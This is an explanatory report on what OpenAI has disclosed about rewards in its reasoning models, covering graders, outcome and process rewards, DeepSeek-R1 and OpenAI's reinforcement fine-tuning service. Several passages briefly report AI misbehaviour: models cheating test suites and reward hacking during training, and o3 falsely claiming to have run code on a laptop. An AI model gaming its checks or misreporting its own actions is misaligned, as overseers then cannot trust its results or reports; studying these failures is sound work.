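# What Is Publicly Known About Reward Design in OpenAI's o-Series Models

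## How a reasoning model is rewarded, and how OpenAI's statements are weighed

OpenAI's o-series is a family of large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The series later included o1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI then used the same kind of training, reinforcement learning, for its GPT-5 and GPT-6 models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure changes the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

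A model trained this way learns to produce whatever earns reward, so the reward's design affects how it solves problems, which requests it refuses and which shortcuts it takes. OpenAI has never published the full design, but it has described parts of it in launch posts, research papers, product documentation, talks and system cards (the safety reports it issues with its models).

### From prompt to reward

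A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, a stage known as pre-training. Giambattista Parascandolo, who leads a research team at OpenAI, said in an October 2024 talk that this stage falls short for reasoning because people seldom write down their inner monologue, so a model finds little of it to imitate (OpenAI Forum, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, 2024). OpenAI therefore let the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

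Parascandolo's slides included a sum that can stand in for a training task. A shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighs 7 kilograms. How many kilograms did it sell? GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before the reasoning line, answered 46 when asked outright and 322, the right answer, when asked to think first. He was showing what a change of prompt could do without any training. In a training run the same sum would go through these steps:

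1. The training program gives the model the prompt.
2. The model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, and then the answer. Chance plays a part in each word it picks, so the program can draw several different attempts, say eight, from one prompt.
3. A grader, meaning any program or model that turns an attempt into a score, compares each answer with 322 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
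4. The algorithm updates the model. If two of the eight attempts match, the average reward is 0.25. The two correct attempts beat the average by 0.75 and become more likely; the other six fall short of it by 0.25 and become less likely.

Let x be the prompt, z the chain of thought, y the answer and θ the model's adjustable parameters. Training adjusts θ to maximize the expected reward E[R(x, z, y)]. The textbook update moves θ in the direction (R − b) · ∇ log π(z, y | x), where π(z, y | x) is the probability that the model produces z and y given x, and b is the average reward. Because this probability includes z, an update changes the reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer.

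The grader in this example gives an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer or result. It is also a verifiable reward, meaning an outcome reward that comes from a check such as a reference answer or software tests. A process reward would instead score each step, such as 29 × 7 = 203, 17 × 7 = 119, and the addition. Outcome rewards require few resources and leave the model free to find its own method, but they give full marks to an attempt in which two errors cancel out and nothing to one that goes wrong only in the last line. Process rewards can penalize the errors in the first case and credit the correct steps in the second. However, they need something that can judge a step, and the model may learn to produce steps that score well rather than to reason well.

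Many tasks have no reference answer to compare an attempt against. For those, a developer can use a reward model, which is a model either trained to score attempts or prompted with criteria for scoring them. The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024) breaks into supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling on human preferences, and reinforcement learning against the resulting reward model. In the usual version, people see two responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit the reward model r so that the probability of a person choosing A over B is modelled as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training therefore optimizes for an estimate of human approval, which may not track correctness.

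A developer can also combine all of these. One run might add a test-suite result, a reward-model score and a length penalty, each multiplied by a weight. The weights would determine how much reward a correct answer gets when people dislike it.

### The models concerned

| Release | Models | Description |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | An early version of o1, and a smaller, cheaper model for science, mathematics and code |
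| December 2024 | o1 | The full model |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | A small successor, strong in coding |
| April 2025 | o3, o4-mini | The first reasoning models to use and combine every tool in ChatGPT |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | A version of o3 that thinks for longer |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking, with mini and nano versions | The reasoning models inside GPT-5 |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 | Later models of the GPT-5 line |
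| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | A new flagship, and cheaper models |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | A fast model for operating computers |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Successors to the September models |

According to OpenAI's own list of releases, GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and Terra on 26 October. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November. A model's general release can come months after its announcement. OpenAI opened applications to test o3 on 20 December 2024, as *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) records, and released the model generally about four months later.

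### What OpenAI says about training in general

OpenAI gave its basic account in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the launch post for o1-preview. It wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm teaches the model to think productively with its chain of thought, in a "highly data-efficient training process". It said the model learns to recognise and correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, rose steadily with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking when answering.

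OpenAI's system card for o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025) repeats the account that, through training, the models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The card for o3 and o4-mini of 16 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) does too, and OpenAI's later cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 contain nearly the same paragraph. The similar wording is poor evidence that the rewards stayed the same, because the paragraph is so general that it would still be accurate after almost any change to them.

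In the OpenAI Forum talk, Ahmed El-Kishky, one of the o1 researchers, listed error correction among the "emergent behaviors" that come up under reinforcement learning. If the behaviour emerged, the model more likely "learns to correct its mistakes" because corrections help it earn a reward for something else, such as a right answer, than because OpenAI rewarded each correction. But El-Kishky did not say what earned reward, and a process reward could instil the same habits.

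In the launch post for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased training compute by another order of magnitude, this time in reinforcement learning, and still saw clear gains. Nat McAleese of OpenAI likewise attributed o3's lead over o1 to the larger scale of reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach both models when and how to use tools. The compute figure is a ratio to a baseline that OpenAI has not published. It measures how much training compute increased but doesn't show what the training rewarded.

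The system cards name only broad data sources. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI listed publicly available internet data, information from third-party partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. For o3-mini, it listed public data and custom datasets built in-house, and said it used both in pre-training. Neither card distinguishes training text from the problems on which a model earned reward.

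Someone trying to rebuild the reward from these documents would lack:

- the formula: whether a wrong answer scores zero or less than zero, whether partial credit exists, whether long reasoning costs anything;
- the mix of graders, that is, how much of the reward came from reference answers, test suites, reward models or people;
- the weights that settle conflicts between those graders;
- the name of the learning algorithm;
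- the number of tasks, their division among subjects and how often the model saw each one. The phrase "data-efficient" comes with no figure.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a study of o1-preview's errors, acknowledges that the exact details of how o1 works are not public. TechTalks' *What to know about o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI’s new reasoning models* (2025) likewise concluded that there were no public details of those models' architecture or training data, apart from the importance of reinforcement learning.

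Direct questions have revealed little about the reward design. At the OpenAI Forum, an audience member asked whether o1 was good only at mathematics because "the reward model was heavily focused at math". The researchers disagreed that o1 was good only at mathematics, pointing to coding, physics, chemistry, biology and law, but neither confirmed nor denied that a reward model existed. This report does not treat a premise as a statement by OpenAI just because a speaker left it unchallenged.

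Most of the graders OpenAI describes in these documents measure finished models. In the o1 launch post, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, and 93% when a "learned scoring function" re-ranked 1,000 attempts. That function chose among answers after training had ended, and OpenAI did not say that it, or anything like it, had supplied reward during training. OpenAI also had o1-preview mark long answers about biological threats against detailed rubrics, and used the marks in a risk assessment of o3 and o4-mini. These passages are relevant because a company with a good automatic scorer has an obvious motive to use it as a source of reward in training, but they are evidence about testing.

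### Stated, implied, inferred

Because the record is so patchy, each claim about OpenAI's rewards needs a label for where it comes from. Three grades are enough.

A claim is *stated* when OpenAI made it about the named model. For example, OpenAI wrote in the launch post for o3 and o4-mini that it trained both models to use tools through reinforcement learning, so that claim is stated.

A claim is *implied* when it follows from what OpenAI said about something closely related. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI partly credited the model's better alignment to improvements in "our grading during reinforcement learning". Later the same month, it wrote in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it had trained the two cheaper models "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra" and that they shared in Astra's advances in alignment. Sol and Luna therefore probably had the improved grading too.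 Implied claims get a separate grade because such inferences are uncertain. Here, "similar" methods could include a different grader, or none in some part of the training.

A claim is *inferred* when outsiders reconstructed it. For example, *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) says that OpenAI "possibly" used Proximal Policy Optimization, a common algorithm that changes a model in small, stable increments. It also offers the hypothesis that each reasoning step was rewarded according to how well it helped to solve the problem, which would be a process reward. The Decoder, writing about o3-mini, guessed that OpenAI had generated science and mathematics tasks with clearly right or wrong answers for the reinforcement learning, which fits an outcome reward. The two guesses concern different models and could both be true, but nothing in OpenAI's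 general account favours either one. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) presents a roadmap for reproducing o1 in which reward design is one of four components and is meant to supply "dense and effective signals". The roadmap could work well even if OpenAI used a different method.

The grades show who made a claim and what it is about, not how likely it is to be true. An inference can rest on strong evidence, while a stated claim can be too vague to be useful. OpenAI is also the only source for nearly all of its stated claims.

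### Why a statement about one model may not hold for another

OpenAI sometimes says that two models share a training method. Hongyu Ren, who worked on o1-mini, told the OpenAI Forum audience that it went through "the same high compute reinforcement learning process" as the larger model, though its pre-training data was weighted more toward reasoning. Without such a statement, a reader has to assume that training may have changed between models, because the documents show that OpenAI changes it often. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI "completely rebuilt" its safety training data, adding new refusal prompts on biological threats, malware and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). A detail about how o1 was rewarded for refusals might therefore not apply to those models.

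One model name can cover several versions that were trained differently. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI distinguished the launched model from "pre-mitigation" research versions, which had different post-training (all training after pre-training, including reinforcement learning) and were actively trained not to refuse. The model that competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, started from o1, but OpenAI trained it further on programming, so its results are not evidence about o1's own rewards.

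OpenAI's statements about a product can also be misread, because a product can combine parts that learn from different signals. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 included a router, which decided whether a quick model or a reasoning model should take a question. OpenAI said that it trains the router continuously on signals such as users switching models, how often people prefer a response, and measured correctness. It said this only about the router, not about what GPT-5's reasoning models are rewarded for. Similarly, OpenAI has described a fine-tuning service, where customers supply the graders, and a judge model that scores answers against OpenAI's safety rules. Each description is good evidence about the system it covers and weaker evidence about related systems.

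In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI says that Astra is not a fine-tune of any earlier model and that the summary's information about the types and quantities of training data also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". None of the launch posts or system cards described here includes a similar statement that information about rewards applies to later releases.

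## Rewards for correct answers in mathematics and code

Most outside accounts of o1's training start with verifiable rewards, which come from checking mathematics answers against reference answers and running code against test suites. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successful models trained with such rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its reward rules. OpenAI has not published its own, so the claim that o1 was trained this way depends on remarks in papers and interviews and on how closely R1 resembles OpenAI's models.

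### What OpenAI has said about checkable problems

OpenAI's most detailed document on reasoning models and code is *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It compares o1, early versions of o3, and o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further for the 2024 informatics olympiad. OpenAI calls contest problems "objectively gradable", meaning that a computer can run a program on test inputs and check whether the outputs are right. OpenAI gives this as a reason to use such problems to evaluate models, but does not say in the paper what it rewarded in training.

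"Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models" briefly describes o1-ioi's training. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning from o1, concentrated on challenging programming problems, and guided the model to write its answers in the olympiad's submission format. The paper does not state that programs earned reward by passing tests, but this is a reasonable inference because a test suite is the obvious grader for a programming problem. The clearest evidence for it comes from training runs in which models cheated their test suites, which a later section describes.

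The paper describes checks that the models run during an attempt, before any grader sees the result, which makes them distinct from rewards. OpenAI reports that o1 can check whether its code compiles and run it on the sample tests that come with a problem. When a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second program that is slow but simple, then compares the two programs' outputs. OpenAI says that o3's strategies "emerged naturally from end-to-end RL". This behaviour fits a test-based reward, because rewarding correct programs would favour attempts that include such checks. It would also fit a reward model that detected bugs well.

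According to the paper, OpenAI guarded against leaked test problems by testing o1 on contests from Codeforces, a programming competition site, that took place after the data cut-off "for both pretraining and RL". The separate mention of reinforcement learning (RL) is a smaller clue that OpenAI thought contest problems might be among o1's training tasks.

The o1 team has been less direct in interviews. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, the hosts asked why o1 was so good at science and mathematics. Brown pointed to problems, such as Sudoku, whose solutions are much easier to recognise than to find. Naming the capital of Bhutan is at the other extreme, because someone who doesn't know it can't check a guess either. Brown thought science and mathematics problems tend to resemble Sudoku, and that this was a big factor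 in o1's gains.

This gap between finding a solution and recognising one could help in two ways. A grader can easily check which training attempts succeeded, and a finished model can test its own ideas while it thinks. Brown had introduced the gap to explain the second, why some problems benefit from longer thinking. When a host asked whether the method stayed the same for problems that are harder to verify, Lightman didn't answer that question and talked instead about what OpenAI hoped to learn from people using o1.

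At the OpenAI Forum event in October 2024, the reply to the question about a reward model focused on mathematics included "we prioritize STEM", which describes the subjects but not how OpenAI graded them. Someone else asked about formal verification, in which software checks a proof line by line. Parascandolo said only that he thought OpenAI would eventually include everything.

Sheryl Hsu worked on the experimental OpenAI model that reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), she said that reasoning models had previously been very good at easily verified tasks, such as a problem with one correct number. The olympiad requires proofs that run for pages. Hsu listed "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the project's general-purpose advances, and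 said of this work, "It's not in GPT‑5".

If grading longer mathematical work was new in mid-2025, then o1 and o3 presumably learned mathematics mainly from problems with single answers. This evidence is indirect, though stronger than anything in the launch posts. But Hsu mentioned grading together with working on hard problems for a long time, so her comment about GPT-5 may refer to the combination. She also didn't explicitly say that the earlier models were rewarded for matching a number. Sequoia Capital's later episode, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, draws the same contrast, describing the olympiad work as general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify.

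Jerry Tworek, who led the o1 project, discussed verifiers and reward design in The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025). According to Kowalski's summary in *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, Tworek said that OpenAI's researchers had long tried out reinforcement learning ideas on programming puzzles. He also reportedly said that reinforcement learning works wherever someone can evaluate a result and compute a feedback signal, even when answers are not simply right or wrong. This second-hand account concerns the method in general, so it is weak evidence about o1's rewards.

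Outsiders also argue from o1's strengths. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* uses o1 as its example of how reinforcement learning works best where rewards are verifiable. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argues more generally in The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* that developers can train efficiently only on tasks with clear feedback, and must otherwise hope that skills carry over. OpenAI's launch results fit this argument. People preferred o1-preview's answers to those of GPT-4o, an earlier model without o1's reasoning training, by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some natural-language tasks.

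However, the same pattern could appear because OpenAI prioritised science and mathematics, or because those subjects benefit more from long thinking, and all three explanations may be true.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Because OpenAI has not disclosed its algorithm, the arithmetic below illustrates the principle only.

One problem in *Lecture 5*, which accompanies the textbook, is to find the sum of the primes less than 20. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, so the answer is 77. If three of a model's eight attempts end in 77 and earn a reward of 1, and the other five earn 0, the average reward is 0.375. Each correct attempt is then 0.625 above the average, and each wrong one is 0.375 below it.

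This reward can reinforce a habit that is not itself graded. Suppose that two of the three correct attempts re-checked the list of primes before adding, but only one of the five wrong attempts did. The push towards re-checking is 2 × 0.625 − 1 × 0.375, or +0.875, and the push towards skipping the check is 1 × 0.625 − 4 × 0.375, or −0.875. On a single problem, re-checking might be more common in the correct attempts by chance. Over thousands of problems, these chance effects tend to cancel out and the useful habits remain, so error correction could emerge from rewarding only correct answers.

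The choice of problems also matters. In this example, if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in about 92% of cases. A developer therefore needs problems that are hard but solvable for the current model, and needs new ones as the model improves.

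For code, the grader would run each program against tests that the model had not seen. The developer must decide whether a program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9 or nothing. The two rules can produce quite different scores. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 project-style coding tasks, OpenAI reports that o1 completed 63.92% of tasks at the first attempt but passed 75.80% of test cases on average. Partial credit lets the model learn from a task before it can solve all of it, but also rewards programs that handle the easy cases and fail on the hard one. OpenAI hasn't said which rule it used in training.

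A test suite can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's corrected version of a benchmark of real software problems called SWE-bench, was meant to fix tests that failed correct solutions or were too specific. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited in SWE-bench Verified still had tests that reject correct solutions. It had picked problems that models often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark may be lower. A training grader with the same fault would penalize a model for correct solutions.

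### The learned scoring function

OpenAI's o1 launch post describes only two uses of its "learned scoring function", both after training. The function may still have been a reward model, as its name suggests.

The first was the re-ranking of AIME answers, which raised o1's score from 74% to 93%. The score was 83% when OpenAI instead took the most common answer among 64 attempts, so roughly half of the 19-point gain was possible without a scoring function.

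The second use was at the 2024 informatics olympiad, where o1-ioi could submit 50 programs per problem. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes how OpenAI chose them:

1. OpenAI split each problem into the subtasks for which the olympiad awards points, and sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. The model wrote generators for random test inputs, along with validators to check that the inputs were legal. OpenAI kept 256 inputs per subtask.
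3. OpenAI grouped together programs that gave identical outputs on all of these inputs.
4. It scored each program using the learned scoring function, errors on the model-written inputs, and failures on the olympiad's public tests. It had tuned the penalty weights on problems from earlier years.
5. It submitted the best program from the best group, lowered that group's score, and moved on to the next subtask.

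The system earned 213 points, while fifty random submissions per problem would have earned 156 on average. The whole procedure produced the 57-point gain, and OpenAI doesn't report how much of it came from the scoring function. Results from simulated Codeforces contests suggest that the scoring function's share may have been modest. Without selection, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 in those contests. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised this to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214. The public tests therefore accounted for 285 of the 407 rating points gained, and the scoring function and the remaining steps together accounted for the other 122.

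OpenAI later gave the same olympiad problems to o3. For each problem, OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs from the model and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate, without using a scoring function. These submissions scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

OpenAI had previously built models solely to choose among answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a model to rank 100 candidate solutions to each school mathematics problem and kept the top one. They didn't use its scores as reward. The function in the launch post could have developed from that work. It could also have supplied reward for o1, particularly on problems without a reference answer, but neither of its uses at test time shows that it did.

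### Whether o1 also earned reward for its steps

In late 2024, outsiders disagreed about whether o1 had learned from final answers alone or also from process rewards. In a talk that year, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, the computer scientists Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter sorted the possibilities into four groups. OpenAI might have trained the model to imitate its successful attempts, used a model that scored partial solutions, guided the model with a search procedure like those in game-playing programs, or built training examples in which wrong turns led to corrections. Rush thought a method involving process rewards was the most likely.

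OpenAI published the best-known experiment on process rewards in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions. They trained a process reward model on these labels and an outcome reward model on whether final answers were correct. For each problem in a test set, each model then chose the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. The process model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the outcome model did so for 72.4%.

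OpenAI's credits for o1 list Lightman, Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever, who all co-wrote the 2023 paper, as foundational contributors. There was also a technical argument: a score for each step carries more information per attempt than a single score at the end, which would fit OpenAI's description of its training as highly data-efficient.

The case is weaker than it looks. The 2023 experiment used the reward models to choose among finished solutions, as OpenAI later did with the learned scoring function. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the paper doesn't show that training against step scores works better. Training also gives a model many more chances than a single round of selection to find steps that the scorer overrates. The credits also don't list what anyone did on o1.

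The o1 team's recollections suggest otherwise. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he had spent most of his time at OpenAI on mathematics, and that his colleagues had built "various different bespoke systems" for it. Then a model trained with the o1 method beat all of those systems on mathematics tests. Reading its chains of thought, he saw it stop, mark a step as wrong and go back, which he had not expected from a language model. Brown recalled long discussions about how to produce this behaviour. Eventually the team tried letting the model think for longer, at first as a baseline, and the behaviour appeared "almost emergently".

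This fits an account in which the model writes freely and a checker scores the result. It is hard to reconcile with the fourth possibility in Rush and Ritter's list, in which OpenAI would have written the corrections into the training examples. It does not rule out process rewards, because a model rewarded for sound steps might also surprise its developers by backtracking. Lightman didn't say whether the bespoke systems included the step-by-step scorers of 2023. If they did, his story would suggest that OpenAI had stopped using them.

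OpenAI could also have combined the two kinds of reward by using the grader that checks final answers to score individual steps. Suppose a developer stops an attempt halfway, has the model finish it eight times, and gets six correct answers. After one more step, the developer does the same and gets only one correct answer. The step lowered the estimated chance of success from 6/8 to 1/8, so it can receive a process reward of −5/8 without any human labelling. Evidence that OpenAI checked final answers therefore doesn't show whether it also scored steps.

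### DeepSeek-R1 as indirect evidence

The simpler account gained support in January 2025, when DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model. All of the rewards came from fixed rules that compared mathematical answers with a reference, ran programs against tests, and checked that the reasoning and the answer were in the required format. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. OpenAI reported scores of 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for o1 in its launch post. R1-Zero also began to write longer chains of thought and to reconsider its earlier steps.

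DeepSeek's algorithm works much like the example with eight attempts, but it also divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With three correct attempts out of eight, the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the correct attempts get +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero because it found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs. It also reported trying process reward models without success, because it was hard to define a step and to judge whether one was right, and because reward hacking was again a problem.

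R1-Zero showed that rule-based rewards are enough to produce a model that reasons at length and corrects itself. That removed one of the main reasons for thinking that o1 must have used something more elaborate, but it showed only that OpenAI *could* have used such rewards. In November 2024, when DeepSeek's preview model scored close to o1-preview, a commenter on the LessWrong post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding* (2024) warned that nobody yet knew whether the two models shared an algorithm. R1's publication later revealed only DeepSeek's algorithm.

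The finished R1 also relied on more than rules. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* divides its training into four stages. DeepSeek began with example solutions, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Next it filtered the model's outputs into a new training set, about three quarters reasoning problems and the rest general queries. The last stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models for human preferences. If o1 followed a similar plan, answer checks would account for its reasoning but not for the whole model.

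Mark Chen, one of the leaders of the o1 project, wrote on X in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. He didn't say which, and they may not have included the reward design, since reinforcement learning on long chains of thought would count as a core idea whatever the reward was based on. In its competitive programming paper the next month, OpenAI cited DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi k1.5, another Chinese model, as independent evidence that learning to use a chain of thought improves performance in mathematics and programming. The paper didn't compare those models' rewards with OpenAI's own.

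According to Kowalski, Tworek later praised DeepSeek's algorithm because it let American laboratories without advanced reinforcement learning programmes start training reasoning models sooner. Kowalski reads this as a sign that open research is influencing the large laboratories' internal strategies. But the remark, as he reports it, is about laboratories without such a programme, and OpenAI had one.

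The inference that o1 learned mathematics and code at least partly from answer checks is therefore well supported, and Hsu's remark comes close to implying it. The inference that it learned from answer checks *alone* is weaker. OpenAI's launch post says the company could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought, but that does not rule out scoring whether a mathematical step is correct.

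### Whether rewarding right answers made o3 guess more

Some outsiders have tried to infer o3's rewards from its mistakes. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing. In the example with eight attempts, an attempt that ended with "I don't know" would score 0, which is 0.375 below average, so training would discourage it as much as a wrong answer. A model trained this way for longer might come to guess more.

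This idea came from results on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of factual questions about people. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 0.33 for o3 and 0.16 for o1, where a hallucination is a false claim that the model presents as fact. But o3 also had a higher rate of correct answers, 0.59 compared with 0.47 for o1. The two rates for o1 add up to only 0.63, so they are probably shares of all questions, and o1 probably declined to answer most of the rest. OpenAI doesn't report how often its models declined, and the last two columns below depend on this interpretation.

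| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

On these figures, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise would favour o3, by 59 points to 47. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, o1 would lead by 31 to 26. So o3's behaviour is what a reward without penalties would encourage. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause. It attributed o4-mini's poor result partly to its size, since smaller models know fewer facts.

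In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the non-profit research laboratory Transluce reported that o3 had claimed to run code on a laptop when it had no tool for running code. Transluce suggested that outcome-based training may encourage blind guessing. It also suggested a cause unrelated to reward. Because o3 can't see its chain of thought from earlier turns of a conversation, it may invent an account when a user asks how it got a result. That could explain the laptop claim but not the errors on PersonQA, where the model gets the factual question itself wrong.

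A few months later, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by OpenAI researchers Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, made the related argument that pre-training makes some factual errors statistically unavoidable, and that later training fails to remove them because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The paper proposed telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then scores an average of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) points by answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing at 60% confidence loses points on average.

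*Why Language Models Hallucinate* mainly criticizes the way developers evaluate models. It doesn't say that o3 was trained on a reward without penalties for wrong answers, so it offers a possible explanation for o3's hallucinations but doesn't confirm it. Figures that OpenAI published with the paper show that a reasoning model need not guess. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini was about as accurate, at 22%, but it was wrong only 26% of the time and declined 52%. In *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI claimed significant advances in reducing hallucinations, but that statement doesn't specify whether the company had changed the reward, the training data or something else.

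The main difficulty for the guessing explanation is o1, which OpenAI also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning but which seems to have left more than a third of the PersonQA questions unanswered. If a reward of 1 or 0 caused the guessing, it must have affected o3 much more than o1. The reason might be the larger scale of o3's reinforcement learning or a change in the training that teaches a model when to decline. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the reward by training two copies of one model on the same problems, deducting points for wrong answers in only one of them, and comparing how often each declines to answer.

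## The graders in OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service

OpenAI has published one detailed description of how to reward an o-series model, in its customer documentation for reinforcement fine-tuning. In this service, a customer supplies tasks and a grader, and OpenAI trains a reasoning model to score well on those tasks. The documentation covers grader types, formulas and error codes, which OpenAI has never disclosed for the training of o1 or o3. How much readers can infer from it about those models depends on what the service has in common with OpenAI's internal methods.

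### From preview to closure

OpenAI first showed the service in a December 2024 livestream, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The presenters trained o1-mini on about 1,100 cases to name the gene behind a rare disease from a description of the patient's symptoms. The model answered with a ranked list of genes. A grader gave 1 if the correct gene came first and about 0.7 if it came second, with scores falling gradually towards 0 further down the list. On about 200 cases, the trained o1-mini put the right gene first 31% of the time, compared with 25% for the larger o1. At the time, OpenAI recommended the method for "verifiable" tasks that are easy to grade against a correct answer, in fields such as law, science and health care.

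OpenAI opened the service more widely in May 2025, allowing verified organisations to train o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. OpenAI's main guide to the service, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, confirms that o4-mini remained the only model available for it on the company's own platform. Microsoft also offers the method on Azure, its cloud platform. In spring 2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as a private preview, which many subscribers could not use.

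In May 2026, OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning platform. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version published in November.

| Date | Change on OpenAI's platform |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start jobs |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start jobs |
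| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions, and of o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which customers could use as graders |
| 30 November 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of the Evals platform, including the graders that customers use there to test models |
| 11 December 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of o3, another grader model |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start jobs |
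| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled shutdown of the last grader models, from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families |

Active customers could therefore still create fine-tuning jobs in mid-November 2026, but if o4-mini shut down on schedule, OpenAI's platform had no model left for reinforcement fine-tuning. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not said so explicitly. The November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes o4-mini, which is consistent with the model having already shut down.

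### What a grader can see

A training job repeats the usual cycle of sampling responses, scoring them and updating the model. OpenAI calls these "policy-gradient updates", a family that includes the textbook formula given earlier.

A grader's inputs come from the customer's dataset and the model's output. Each row of the dataset can contain a reference answer and any other fields the grader needs. The output can include text, structured data in JSON, audio and tool calls (requests to run an outside program). OpenAI's *Graders* does not list the chain of thought as an available input, so a customer can't reward individual reasoning steps. A customer can ask the model to explain itself in its answer and grade the explanation, but the explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

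### String checks

A string check compares two pieces of text and returns 1 or 0. The customer can test whether the texts are identical, whether they differ, or whether one contains the other, with or without regard to capitalization. OpenAI suggests this grader for simple answers, such as a city name or "yes" or "no".

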